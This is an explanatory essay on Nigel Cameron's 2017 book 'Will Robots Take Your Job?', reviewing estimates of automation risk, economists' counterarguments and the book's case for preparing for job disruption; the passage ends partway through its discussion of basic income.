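# Nigel Cameron's Will Robots Take Your Job? A Plea for Consensus (2017)

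## The debate about automation before the book, 2013 to 2016

Nigel M. de S. Cameron's *Will Robots Take Your Job? A Plea for Consensus* (2017) is a short book about automation and employment. Polity published it on 26 May 2017 in New Human Frontiers, a series in which every title is a question (*Can Science End War?* is another). The main text runs to 121 small pages. Cameron came to the subject from bioethics. According to Fulbright Canada's *Speaker Series* (2016), he had been a research professor and associate dean at the Illinois Institute of Technology, where he led projects on the social effects of biotechnology and nanotechnology. In 2007 he founded the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies (C-PET), a Washington think tank meant to encourage long-term thinking about new technology. He did part of the work on the book at the University of Ottawa, where he held a Fulbright research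 chair in 2015–16, and he dated the preface 24 September 2016. In the acknowledgements he thanks an editor at Polity for suggesting the book.

Cameron argues that nobody knows whether machines will end full employment, the condition in which most people who look for a job can find one. He thinks severe disruption is coming either way, and that leaders should prepare for it even while they disagree about how it will end. When he wrote the book, the debate had been intense for about three years, though its main term was much older.

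### Technological unemployment

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of a "new disease", technological unemployment, which he said arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Cameron uses the passage as an epigraph.

The definition compares two speeds, which distinguishes technological unemployment from other kinds of job loss. Suppose a firm buys software and dismisses its typists. If they find other work within a few weeks, that is ordinary job turnover, which happens all the time in a healthy economy. If the local hospital needs nurses but the typists cannot nurse, or the vacancies are three hundred miles away, they face structural unemployment, which lasts because the workers have the wrong skills or live in the wrong place for the jobs that exist. If firms everywhere shed staff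 faster than people think of new work, there are too few vacancies of any kind, and the unemployment is technological. Retraining will then help some of the typists, but only by putting them ahead of other applicants. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, writes that Keynes also distinguished technological unemployment from the kind that temporary slumps cause.

The categories overlap, since a machine can create a mismatch between workers' skills and the available jobs, and while the mismatch lasts the economy is failing to find new uses for labour, much as Keynes described. The distinction still matters for reading the preface, because Cameron makes a claim of each sort and is more confident about the first. He thinks it clear, "even on a cautious reading", that waves of "rust belt" structural unemployment will hit jobs at both the top and the bottom of the skill scale. (A rust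 belt is a region left with derelict industry and lasting job loss; Cameron extends the term to occupations.) He sees only "a non-trivial risk" that the economy will leave full employment behind altogether.

The epigraph from Keynes leaves out the next sentence of his essay: "But this is only a temporary phase of maladjustment." The cut makes Keynes sound gloomier than he was, since he expected living standards in the more advanced countries to rise between four and eight times over the next century. But it doesn't reverse his position on work. He imagined people sharing what work remained after the maladjustment, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week, rather than everyone going back to full-time jobs.

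### 47% and 9%

Cameron's other epigraph on the subject comes from the political scientist Charles Murray, who in 2016 compared two estimates of the share of American jobs at risk. A study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, put it at 9%, while two Oxford scholars put it as high as 47%. The studies appeared less than three years apart, and nearly all of the gap between their estimates comes from how the researchers counted.

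Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, produced the higher number. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they took 70 occupations and gave each a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations about which they felt surest. Next they described 702 occupations by nine measures from O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor, which stand for things machines were bad at: manual dexterity, originality, persuasion, caring for others and so on. A statistical classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how these measures went with the labels. For each occupation it estimated a hidden score *f* and turned that into a probability of automation,

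*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)),

so that a score of zero means even odds and a high score means near certainty. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability came out above 0.7. Then they added up everyone employed in the high-risk occupations and arrived at 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and checking it against the other half. They did this a hundred times, and the classifier averaged 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was therefore good at reproducing the researchers' judgements, but the test could not show whether those judgements were right. Frey and Osborne concede that the true answer for an occupation will be known only once somebody has automated it.

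Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used Frey and Osborne's Oxford scores but took into account that workers in the same occupation can do quite different tasks. They used an international survey of adults that asks workers what they do, estimated how those tasks (along with education, pay and a few other traits) relate to the scores, and then predicted a score for each worker. Only 9% of US workers scored 70% or more. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, and country figures ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

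The same workers may or may not count as at risk, depending on whether an estimate assesses whole occupations or individual jobs. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, far above their cutoff, so in a group of a hundred clerks, all count as at risk. But Arntz and colleagues report that only 24% of such clerks can do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. If either is enough to bring the other 76 below the cutoff, the count falls to 24. For a hundred retail salespeople, whose occupation Frey and Osborne scored at 92%, the same calculation reduces the count from 100 to 4.

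The lower figure also deserves some suspicion. It still rests on the Oxford group's view of what machines can do, because Arntz and colleagues fed that group's scores into their model. It also depends partly on the 70% cutoff. In their results the scores move from both extremes towards the middle, which steeply reduces the number of people above 70% even if the average score hardly changes. The occupational method is simple, but the task-based one is better. Even so, "9% at risk" does not mean that the other 91% have nothing to worry about, since a worker at 65% is not safe in any ordinary sense.

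Neither number is a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne write that they make "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they give the period only as "perhaps a decade or two". Arntz and colleagues spend much of their paper on the same warning. Firms adopt new technology slowly, for economic and legal reasons among others. In one German survey, just 4% of firms had begun or were about to begin projects under the government's scheme for digital manufacturing. Workers whose tasks a machine takes over can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect fewer losses than the headline figure, but not enough to estimate how many fewer. The 47% figure still spread widely, and it had been in circulation for three years when the journal version of Frey and Osborne's *The future of employment* (2016) went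 online, five days after the date on Cameron's preface.

### Cerf's "No" and Cameron's "Yes"

About ten weeks after the Oxford working paper came out, the Pew Research Center and Elon University began asking people who follow technology for a living whether AI and robotic devices would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. They collected 1,896 answers between 25 November 2013 and 13 January 2014. According to Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 48% answered yes and 52% answered no.

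That split is weak evidence. The organisers invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public, who chose whether to answer, and Pew warns that the results describe only those who did. The written replies are more useful, and Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* (2014) includes many of them with the respondents' names.

Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and by then a vice president at Google, answered "No". He wrote that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed, and he saw no reason to expect anything else this time: "Someone has to make and service all these advanced devices." This is close to what Cameron calls the conventional wisdom, that new technology always creates enough new jobs to replace those it destroys. Cameron answered "Yes. Far more." He called the issue "huge and almost entirely unaddressed" and predicted that "Gcars" (presumably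 Google's self-driving cars) and MOOCs, university courses taught online to huge classes, would be "the default". The rest of his reply only pointed to a commentary and a roundtable. He gave hardly any argument for his answer, while Cerf gave one that may be too quick.

Cameron is much less certain in the book. In the preface he allows that a future with little work for people "may be an exaggeration", or may be a long way off. In an endorsement printed by the publisher, Tom Standage of *The Economist* sums up the book's answer to its title question as "we don't know". Standage had also answered the Pew survey, and was worried because earlier technological revolutions had moved more slowly, which gave people time to retrain. The respondent closest to the book's eventual position was probably John Markoff, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, who complained that the form had no box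 for his answer, "too hard to predict".

It would be unfair to make too much of the change, because the web form required a yes or no answer, and predicting net job losses by 2025 is different from predicting the end of full employment at some unstated date. But anyone who quotes "Far more" as the book's thesis is quoting a different text.

### Lunch in Menlo Park and other encounters

The book does repeat the survey reply's complaint that hardly anyone in charge was dealing with the issue. Cameron supports it in the preface with a series of personal stories.

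The first conversation took place over lunch in Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley, with two partners from a global law firm. Cameron had come to talk about getting Washington more interested in innovation. The senior partner wanted to know when someone would develop innovations that create jobs instead of destroying them. Soon afterwards, at a dinner in Washington, Cameron sat beside a top official of the Department of Labor and asked who on her team was working on the question. She told him that no one was, and changed the subject.

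C-PET was setting up a discussion with a leading government economist, the technology writer Marshall Brain and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. Cameron asked someone at the federation who was working on automation there and again heard that no one was. At the meeting, the union's representative seemed unworried, so Cameron tried to goad him by asking what would happen if self-driving trucks left the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, with no members in ten or fifteen years. The question had little effect. A similar meeting in London went the same way, and Cameron concluded that even labour leaders are afraid of being called Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The American meeting is probably the roundtable he mentions in his survey reply, which would place it before the middle of January 2014.

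In the last story, however, Cameron spoke to a group of economists at the World Bank. He expected them to tell him that economics proves all will be well, but none of them did.

Cameron's stories are believable, and the survey reply gives the union one some outside support, but they are weak evidence of official neglect. He doesn't name the people he questioned or date the conversations, so nobody can check what they meant. The Labor Department official was answering for her own team, and others in the department may have been studying the subject. The World Bank economists' silence might have meant agreement, doubt or politeness.

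The union stories also conflate inattention with disagreement. When someone at the AFL-CIO says that nobody there is working on automation, that is neglect, at least at that moment. But a union representative who stays calm on hearing the point about the Teamsters may simply think it wrong. Later events suggest that the unions began to pay attention but still disagreed. Route Fifty's *Automation Presents Workforce Challenges—and Opportunities* (2018) describes a "Future of Work" event at the AFL-CIO's headquarters in May 2018, a year after the book. John Schmitt, of the Economic Policy Institute, told the audience that technology would displace workers from some and perhaps many jobs, but that there was "no reason to think technology will eliminate work in the economy as a whole".

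Washington was discussing automation before the book too. In October 2015 the think tank Brookings (2015) held a forum on robots, AI and the workforce, and asked how people would get health care and pensions if society needed fewer workers. The OECD's employment directorate had commissioned the paper by Arntz and colleagues. Cameron admits in the preface that a discussion had begun, "at least on the fringe of public life", and makes the narrower charge that political leaders were still avoiding the subject. He may well have been right, but the people in his stories are lawyers, a department official, trade unionists and economists. The only politician he mentions meeting or hearing from is Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a former president of Brazil, who had written to invite him to a conference on the world in a hundred years' time.

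## The book's case against reassurance, 2017

Vint Cerf stayed calm because he expected new jobs to replace the old ones, and the trade unionists Cameron met apparently thought the same. Cameron answers them in the introduction, "Time to Stop Being Naive", and in the first three of the book's four chapters, where he develops the preface's two claims that upheaval is coming in any case and that there may be a lasting shortage of jobs. Even if Cerf is right, his argument deals only with the shortage.

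### Upheaval without a shortage of jobs

Suppose an economy has 100 million jobs. Over twenty years machines eliminate 30 million of them and employers create 30 million others, so the total never changes. Every year 1.5 million people still lose their jobs to machines. If they need three months on average to find another, unemployment runs about 0.4 percentage points higher than it otherwise would. If they need three years, because they have the wrong skills or live in the wrong town, it runs 4.5 points higher.

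In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the MIT economist David Autor recalls that President Johnson set up a commission in 1964, during an earlier scare about automation. Its members concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", which is the conventional wisdom. But they took the disruption from lost jobs seriously enough to recommend two years of free college or vocational training, government jobs for the long-term unemployed and a guaranteed minimum income.

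Cameron later overstated the upheaval in an article for the Christian charity CARE. CARE dates the article June 2019, although parts of it seem to come from 2017. In it, he writes that "report after report" has suggested that between a third and a half of present jobs in the developed economies "will be lost" within 15 to 25 years. The book's epigraph uses the phrase "at risk", which is what the researchers meant, and the lower of its two estimates is only 9%. His argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration, since a much smaller loss would still be hard on the people affected.

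### From taxi drivers to emergency rooms

The first chapter, "Non-Human Resources", surveys what Cameron calls machine intelligence, meaning artificial intelligence and robotics that do work people used to do. Petar Jandrić, who reviewed the book for the journal *Prometheus*, lists the sectors Cameron covers: transport, law, finance, computer services and management, education, elder care and nursing, and psychology and psychiatry. According to the book blogger quippe, Cameron describes research predicting that lawyers and teachers will be affected as much as taxi and lorry drivers, and he points out that programmers could make themselves obsolete. The index has entries for a humanoid care companion called ChihiraAico and for machine intelligence on company boards.

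*Are the Robots coming for our jobs?* (Cameron, 2021) repeats the book's example of trained bears losing film work. More than fifty auditioned for the 1988 film *The Bear*, but none did for *The Revenant* in 2015, because its grizzly was computer-generated. It's an odd example for his purpose, because the bears and their trainers lost work but people had to create the computer-generated grizzly.

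The breadth of the survey matters because displaced workers need other sectors to move into. When farms shed labour, factories and later offices took people on. If machines enter every sector at about the same time, there may be no sector left to absorb these workers. Autor quotes an early version of this worry from a *Time* article of February 1961, which warned that office and service jobs had so far made up for many of the losses in factories, but that automation was starting to eliminate office jobs too. *Time* was partly right. Clerical and sales jobs did shrink as a share of American employment after 1980, but people kept finding other work.

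Cameron pays particular attention to driverless cars, and the blog Reading Glutton summarizes his account of their effects. Taxi, truck and Uber drivers lose their jobs first. If people can easily summon a car, fewer will own one, so there is less work making and repairing cars. And if driverless cars crash less often, hospital emergency rooms lose many of their patients.

No machine does the mechanic's or the nurse's job in this chain. Frey and Osborne scored each occupation by whether a machine could perform its tasks, so their method cannot account for people who lose work because their customers have gone.

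Each link is less certain than the one before, though, and the link from ownership to manufacture is weaker than it looks. If ten households each drive 10,000 miles a year in cars that last 150,000 miles, each car lasts fifteen years, and together the households buy two new cars every three years. If two shared driverless cars cover the same 100,000 miles a year instead, each does 50,000 and wears out in three years. Ownership falls by 80%, but the factory still sells two cars every three years. In reality, cars also rust with age, so sharing them would reduce sales, while cheap rides might lead people to travel further, which would raise sales. Emergency rooms treat far more people for reasons other than road accidents. The chain also includes only the losses. Passengers who spend less on travel will spend the money on something else, which may create jobs.

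### Machines that take the worker's place

Workers have lived with machines for two centuries, so Cameron needs a reason why this time could be different. He finds one in a 2013 lecture to economists by Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The lecture also supplied the title of the second chapter, "The Stupid Luddite People". In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, Summers (2014) recalls the debate about automation when he was a student in the early 1970s. The "stupid Luddite people" thought machines would take all the jobs, while the "smart progressive people" understood that more output meant more income and therefore more demand. Summers was taught that the smart people were right, but is now "not so completely certain".

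Summers explains his doubt with a small change to a standard formula. Economists usually write output as *Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital (machines, for short) and *L* is labour. If these are the only two ingredients, more machines make each worker more productive and wages rise. Summers supposes that owners can instead use some of their machines as workers:

*Y* = *F*(*βK*, *L* + *λ*(1 − *β*)*K*).

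Here *β* is the share of machines that people use in the ordinary way, and each remaining machine does the work of *λ* workers. Owners move machines into the workers' role until a machine earns the same in either use.

In an economy with 100 machines and 100 workers, where output is the square root of the product of machines and labour, output is 100 and workers receive half of it. If a machine becomes able to do the work of two people, owners switch 25 machines to labour, which leaves 75 in ordinary use and the equivalent of 150 workers. Output rises to about 106, but the wage falls by 29% and the workers' share of income drops from a half to a third. Buying more machines no longer raises the wage. If the stock doubles to 200, owners use enough of the new machines as labour to keep the wage the same.

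Nobody in this example becomes unemployed, because the wage falls until employers want everyone. The formula therefore supports a fear about pay more directly than a fear about jobs. Joblessness requires a further assumption, such as a minimum wage or pay so low that people give up work. Summers moves towards predicting joblessness when he says that some kinds of workers may be unable to earn enough to live on. In one sentence of the 2021 chapter, Cameron goes further and says that if machines regularly do what labour did before, "the machines will have all the jobs", which the formula doesn't show.

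Summers is also an awkward ally for the book, because his position is closer to that of the smart progressive people of his student days. *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments*, from the think tank the Roosevelt Institute, reproduces remarks in which he says that "what we need is more demand" and tighter labour markets, so that firms have to chase workers.

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener made much the same argument as the 2013 lecture, without the algebra. Cameron borrows Wiener's phrase "slave economy" in the preface and quotes the reasoning behind it in the 2021 chapter. Wiener called the automatic machine the "precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and said that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. This reasoning holds for people who actually compete with the machine. Wiener also predicted unemployment that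 would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", but it had not come when Cameron wrote 66 years later.

Charles Murray, whose 2016 article supplied one of the book's epigraphs, can't think of new blue-collar occupations to replace more than a fraction of the 4 million jobs he expects taxi and truck drivers to lose. When motor vehicles replaced horses, he writes in a passage that Cameron quotes in 2021, anyone could see that they would need drivers and mechanics. But cars also created jobs that were harder to foresee. Autor points to the roadside motels and fast-food restaurants that sprang up to serve motorists. Murray's failure to picture new jobs is therefore poor evidence that they won't exist.

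Cameron gives no number for the risk in the preface. In the CARE article he writes "Let's say there's a 25% chance", but he doesn't explain why he chose 25.

### Kodak and Instagram

In the 2021 chapter, Cameron compares two photography companies, Kodak and Instagram. He writes that Kodak once employed 145,000 people, while Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. He had made the same comparison in a TEDx talk in Brazil before the book came out.

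The difference of 144,987 jobs between Kodak and Instagram doesn't measure a net loss, because the comparison sets a mature manufacturer against a start-up less than two years old that did different work. Kodak made film, paper and cameras. Instagram let people share pictures taken on phones that other companies made, over networks that other companies ran. A fair count of the jobs gained would include some of those companies' staff, along with anyone who gained a job because families stopped paying for film and spent the money elsewhere. A fair count of the jobs lost would include those in photo shops, which Cameron mentions but the 145,000 figure leaves out.

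The figures show how few people may share in the proceeds. Facebook paid about $77 million for each Instagram employee, and about $345 million for each of the 55 employees at WhatsApp, the messaging service it bought for $19 billion. This fits a worry in the preface, that economic power is moving from workers to the owners of capital, better than it fits the end of full employment.

### The Luddites and the rust belt

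According to quippe, Cameron argues in the second chapter that fear of the word "Luddite" keeps people from questioning whether new jobs will make up for lost ones. In the CARE article he calls it "a four-letter word" that people use to discredit the speaker and avoid the argument. He has a point about the word's force. In *Larry Summers' Martin Feldstein Speech* (2014), a post on the blog The Grumpy Economist, an economist says he might have called the lecture "neo-Luddite" if the term had no negative connotations. Still, he found parts of it "really interesting" and his colleagues discussed it over lunch, so the label evidently didn't silence Summers or his audience.

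The original Luddites had better reasons than the insult "Luddite" suggests. Cameron gives his fullest account of them after the book, in an UnHerd article that he dates to July 2018. He explains that skilled weavers had worked at home until factory owners brought in machines simple enough for unskilled people, including children, to run. Children made up about half of the factory workers. Cameron cites Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, for the claim that the unskilled share of British workers rose from 20% to 40% between 1700 and 1850.

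In the 2021 chapter he adds figures from research on the Industrial Revolution. Output per worker rose by 46%, real wages by 14% and working hours by 20%. Output per hour therefore rose by about 22% (1.46 / 1.20). If the wage figure means total earnings over the same years, hourly pay fell by about 5% (1.14 / 1.20).

Other estimates show a much smaller gap between pay and output. ITIF (2020), a think tank friendly to new technology, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by 16%. His figures show workers getting most of a small gain, whereas Cameron's show them missing most of a large one. The two sets of figures cover different years, which may explain part of the difference, and Britain's fast-growing population would have held wages down even without machines. But a 12% rise over half a century is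 still slow, and it supports Cameron's view that the benefits can come too late for the people who live through the change.

It does not support Cameron's use of the same history against Cerf. In 2021 he says it is "not right" that technology has historically created more jobs than it destroyed, but his evidence is about pay, skill and hours, while Cerf was talking about the number of jobs. Cameron had already agreed with Cerf on that point in UnHerd, writing that the Industrial Revolution "led to more jobs, better jobs".

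Cameron's preface names the economist David Ricardo among those who anticipated a shift away from full employment. Ricardo first welcomed machinery, then changed his mind and concluded that replacing human labour with it is "often very injurious to the class of labourers". But the sentence Cameron quotes in 2021 is about harm to workers, which they can suffer while jobs remain plentiful. Ricardo also didn't want to stop the machines, because he thought other countries would use them if Britain didn't.

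Cameron draws his more recent examples of upheaval from particular places. The third chapter is "Welcome to the Rust Belt", and the index has entries for the decline of British coal mining and for Detroit, under both structural unemployment and the city's bankruptcy. Machines were only one cause of each decline. Detroit's carmakers also lost sales to foreign rivals and moved plants elsewhere, and Britain switched from coal to other fuels. The causes matter less to Cameron's argument than the aftermath, in which new jobs elsewhere in the country did little to help many of the people left behind.

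The idea of a rust belt is harder to apply to occupations than to places. When a car plant closes, nearby shops lose customers and the city loses taxes, so the damage spreads. Paralegals live in many cities, and those who lose their jobs have other employers nearby. But according to the publisher's description of the book, the new rust belt will affect "literally hundreds of different kinds of jobs simultaneously". If so, many of those employers will be cutting staff too.

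### Bank tellers and the economists' reply

Cameron knew the best arguments on the other side. His index lists Autor's essay and *Learning by Doing*, by the economist James Bessen. Autor argues that most jobs combine many tasks, and that when a machine takes over some of them, the rest become more valuable, provided they still need a person.

He borrows a model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product fails if any step in making it fails. Suppose a worker does one of ten steps, and the other nine each go right 90% of the time. If she raises her success rate from 90% to 99%, the chance of a good product rises by 3.5 percentage points. If machines take over the other nine steps and get each right 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 8.2 points, so it is worth more than twice as much to the firm.

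Bessen's evidence on bank tellers, which Autor reports, shows how this can happen. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet banks employed about 550,000 tellers in 2010, against 500,000 in 1980. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but banks opened over 40% more urban branches, and the remaining tellers spent more time selling loans and credit cards. The publisher's description of Cameron's book begins with "the trend that began with ATMs", even though cash machines are the other side's favourite example.

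Autor himself acknowledges that the example has limits. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers declined as a share of all workers even as their number grew. Icon's *Why the rise of the machines is nothing to be scared of* cites a broader result from Boston University's law school, where Bessen works. It found that automation has eliminated only one of 270 American occupations from 1950, that of lift operator. This is less comforting than it sounds, because an occupation that loses nine in ten of its workers still exists, as British coal mining did long after most of the miners had gone.

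Autor also argues that growing demand creates work for people whose old jobs disappear. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, yet the share of people in paid work rose over the century. As people grew richer, they bought more restaurant meals, haircuts and health care. He calculates that an average American in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people preferred to work more and buy more.

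In *Automation Anxiety*, Daniel Susskind (2025) takes the record back further, to 1760. He says that British unemployment has risen and fallen since then, but that technology has never caused lasting mass unemployment. He does not dismiss the threat from automation, since he and his father wrote one of the books Cameron draws on, about machines replacing professionals. His chart stops in 1900, and a national rate can hide severe hardship in one valley or trade. Still, this is strong evidence against the view that machines normally destroy more work than they create.

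It isn't evidence against upheaval, and neither economist says it is. On upheaval, these critics largely agree with Cameron. Susskind thinks the Luddites were wrong about the number of jobs but had legitimate grievances about pay, quality and status. Autor writes that a labourer who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will generally see his wages fall, and that earlier adjustments were "neither rapid, automatic, nor cheap".

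The historical record supports them on the shortage, but it can't settle the matter, because in every past case there were plenty of tasks machines could not do. Rising demand creates jobs only if employers need people to meet it. Autor accepts that no economic law guarantees every adult a living. His confidence came largely from what machines were still bad at in 2015, above all tasks that need judgement and common sense. His examples included Google's self-driving car, which relied on maps people had prepared by hand and returned control to its human operator when it met an unexpected detour. Ten years later, Susskind began his lecture with examples of machines that drive cars, draft legal contracts and make medical diagnoses.

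## A world without work, and the preparations the book proposes

Some people will welcome the end of full employment if machines bring it about. Social Europe's *The good life after work* traces this hope to Aristotle, who imagined mechanical slaves that would free citizens for higher pursuits. Mill, Marx and Keynes expected capitalism to create so much wealth that people could stop toiling. Cameron has to answer both Cerf and this tradition, because both can make the loss of jobs sound harmless.

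### Heaven or hell

Part of the case for less work comes from everyday experience. In his reply to the Pew Research Center survey, Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, asked how unhappy people were that a dishwasher had replaced washing up by hand. He wrote that the working week had fallen from 70 hours to about 37, and that he expected it to keep falling while the number of jobs held steady.

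Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want more than shorter hours. They urge the labour movement to embrace technological unemployment as an escape from drudgery, according to IEET's *Demanding a Post-Work World*, which discusses their book *Inventing the Future* (2015). Writers who share this hope call for a "post-work" future. An article in the Green European Journal (2018) lists their promises, including a calmer, more equal and more politically engaged life with little or no work.

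I find the argument from freedom stronger than that list.

Someone who needs a job to eat can't easily leave a bad employer. *Post-Work Socialism* (2022) quotes David Calnitsky, who supports a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone whether or not they work, because it gives people "the power to say no". That power would be worth having even if machines took no jobs.

Cameron's index also has an entry for "Boyd, Stowe, on leisure". Boyd, an analyst of the future of work, told the Pew survey that he expected a growing share of people to live on the dole or scrape by on cheap goods. He asked what people are for "in a world that does not need their labor".

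How people fare in a world without work depends largely on who owns the machines. Aristotle's mechanical slaves resemble the "slave economy" that Cameron takes from Wiener, except that Aristotle's citizens own the slaves, whereas Wiener's workers compete with them. Cameron recognizes this and warns in his preface that democracies may struggle to develop "new models of distribution".

Addington's *A World without Work* reports that Cameron had asked in his TEDx talk in Brazil whether such a world would be heaven or hell. The preface to *Will Robots Take Your Job?* allows for both. Machines may "lift the burden of work from our shoulders", but they may also create what Cameron, crediting Keynes, calls a "new leisured class", with "fundamental challenges for human society" once people no longer spend their time earning a living.

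Cameron spells out those challenges in his 2021 chapter rather than in the preface. He writes that people who lose their jobs or have to retire early lose their routines and colleagues as well as their income, and with them part of their sense of self-worth. A student at a Washington university asked him whether her generation would have to retire as soon as they graduated.

One of Cameron's examples partly undermines the objection. After his mother retired, she worked in three charity shops in Edinburgh, each for a day or two a week. He concludes that people who retire successfully usually create something very like another job. But she had a routine and colleagues without earning a wage, presumably while living on a pension. The professionals whose lives fall apart are a harder case for the post-work writers. But some of the damage may come from being out of work while everyone else has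 a job, and that would ease if few people had one.

The philosopher John Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) grants that a basic income might replace lost wages but not lost meaning, yet argues against despair. He recommends what his subtitle calls "the ludic life", a life of play.

### Agreeing to prepare

Cameron's disruption consensus would have leaders prepare without waiting for Cerf, Summers and the post-work writers to settle these questions. In passages that Jandrić quotes from the book, Cameron wants leaders to combine the possibilities "into a single approach that is focused on risk" and says the responsible course is to "plan for all outcomes that are seriously possible".

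Others made similar arguments. An article in Fortune (2016), published three months before Cameron dated his preface, called prediction "a fool's game" and recommended being ready for each scenario. The economist Diane Coyle (2017), one of the calmer voices in the debate, pointed out in *The rise of robots* that British employment was at a record high, but she still wanted immediate policies to protect the people most likely to lose out.

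In later articles, Cameron explains the reasoning by comparing the future of jobs to other risks. In 2021 he writes that sane people insure their homes against fire although the chance of a fire is tiny. In the CARE article he compares the future of jobs to climate change, as a risk to manage before anyone is certain of the outcome, and ranks it above climate change without explaining why. In 2021 he also cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he says most officials had assumed would not happen. He adds that economies recover from a pandemic, whereas the end of full employment would be permanent.

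Cameron doesn't do the sum, but some invented figures show how it works. Suppose preparing costs 1 unit and averts 10 units of harm if full employment ends. If the chance of that is *p*, preparing pays when

10 × *p* > 1,

which means whenever the chance is above 10%. At the 25% that Cameron offers for illustration in the CARE article, society spends 1 unit to avert an expected 2.5. Someone who puts the chance at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% should both want to prepare, so they can stop arguing about the forecast. Someone who puts it at 5% should refuse. Cerf, who saw no reason to expect anything new, might well be in that position, and Cameron would have to raise his estimate before the consensus could include him.

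The result also depends on how well the preparation works. If it averts only 3 units of harm, the chance of that harm has to exceed 33% to justify the spending, so at 25% the money is wasted on average. Fire insurance pays out whatever started the fire, but the value of retraining and income support depends on the kind of job loss. Retraining does little if there are too few jobs of any kind. Income support is most valuable when jobs have gone for good, though it also helps people who are between jobs.

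Suppose retraining averts 4 units of harm, but only if new jobs appear, and a large income scheme averts 10, but only if they don't. Each costs 1 unit. Someone who thinks the chance of lasting joblessness is 20% should value retraining at 3.2 units and the income scheme at 2. Someone who thinks it is 40% should value them at 2.4 and 4. Both people should buy both policies if they can. If they can afford only one, the better choice depends on the forecast they disagree about.

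Think tanks disagreed about policy in roughly this way. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs (2018) accepted that technology might cause major problems, but its response would be to cut taxes on employment income or deregulate the labour market. It opposed a basic income, arguing that it would be costly, weaken work incentives and give governments dangerous power. In *Managing automation*, IPPR wanted governments to speed up automation. In *These are the droids you're looking for*, Lawson used a "Technological Unemployment Matrix" to guide policymakers, because he thought the outcome depends on AI's net effect on jobs and how flexible the labour market is. That seems more useful than a single approach because it matches policies to the conditions they suit.

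The list of outcomes may also be too short. Peter Fleming, a business school professor quoted in Cass Business School's *Confronting the Robots*, thinks both optimists and pessimists announce the end of work too soon. Despite predictions in the 1990s that machines would take over customer service, call centres came to employ a million people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, with pay and conditions he calls atrocious. If the future holds plenty of bad jobs, neither retraining nor a plan for mass leisure will improve them much. Fleming would start with a living wage and an end to zero-hours contracts, which guarantee workers no hours.

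Cameron's case for acting before the evidence is clear is stronger for education than for income support. Unemployment would probably rise over years, and governments publish the figures every month. They can also set up some kinds of support quickly. In 2020 Britain took about a month to start paying most of the wages of idle workers. Schools take much longer to change, and a child who started at five in 2017 will leave at eighteen in 2030.

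### The public and the government

The fourth chapter, "Building Consensus and Getting Prepared", sets out five preparations, which Jandrić lists. The first is to prepare the public, with leaders framing the discussion. Cameron's CARE article suggests what he had in mind. He congratulates Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, for raising robots and jobs in a conference speech, and complains that he sat through every American presidential debate without hearing a word about them. In the 2021 chapter he quotes Steven Mnuchin, who said in 2017, as US Treasury secretary, that the issue was "not even on our radar screen" and 50 to 100 years away.

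It is hard to decide what a leader's speech should tell people, because a warning that disruption is coming regardless can suggest that nobody has a choice about it. RethinkX's *Doesn't framing the disruption as inevitable shut down debate* answers this worry by separating the technology, which it treats as inevitable, from the outcome, which people can still shape. The publisher's description of Cameron's book makes a similar point: "Robots won't design our future – we will." This leaves open whether governments should slow down some uses of machines.

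The book next proposes preparing the government. Jandrić describes the aim as managing the transition efficiently, but mentions no budget, agency or timetable. Other writers of the period were more specific. Brookings (2016), for example, suggested supporting people outside full-time jobs through accounts to pay for lifelong education, wider profit-sharing, and credits towards benefits for people who volunteer.

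Ewan McGaughey, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Automation, AI and the future of jobs*, says that 42% of British jobs were redundant after the Second World War, but social policy maintained full employment through retraining and redeployment. Those workers had peacetime jobs to go to, so this precedent supports retraining only for a future in which new jobs appear.

### Basic income and earlier retirement

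The third preparation is to seriously consider alternatives such as a universal basic income. quippe reports that the book touches on the idea and notes that it risks creating further disparity in the labour market. Murray's 2016 article argued for a guaranteed income. Cameron's epigraph is Murray's line that a good life must become possible without a job, but Cameron did not adopt Murray's remedy.

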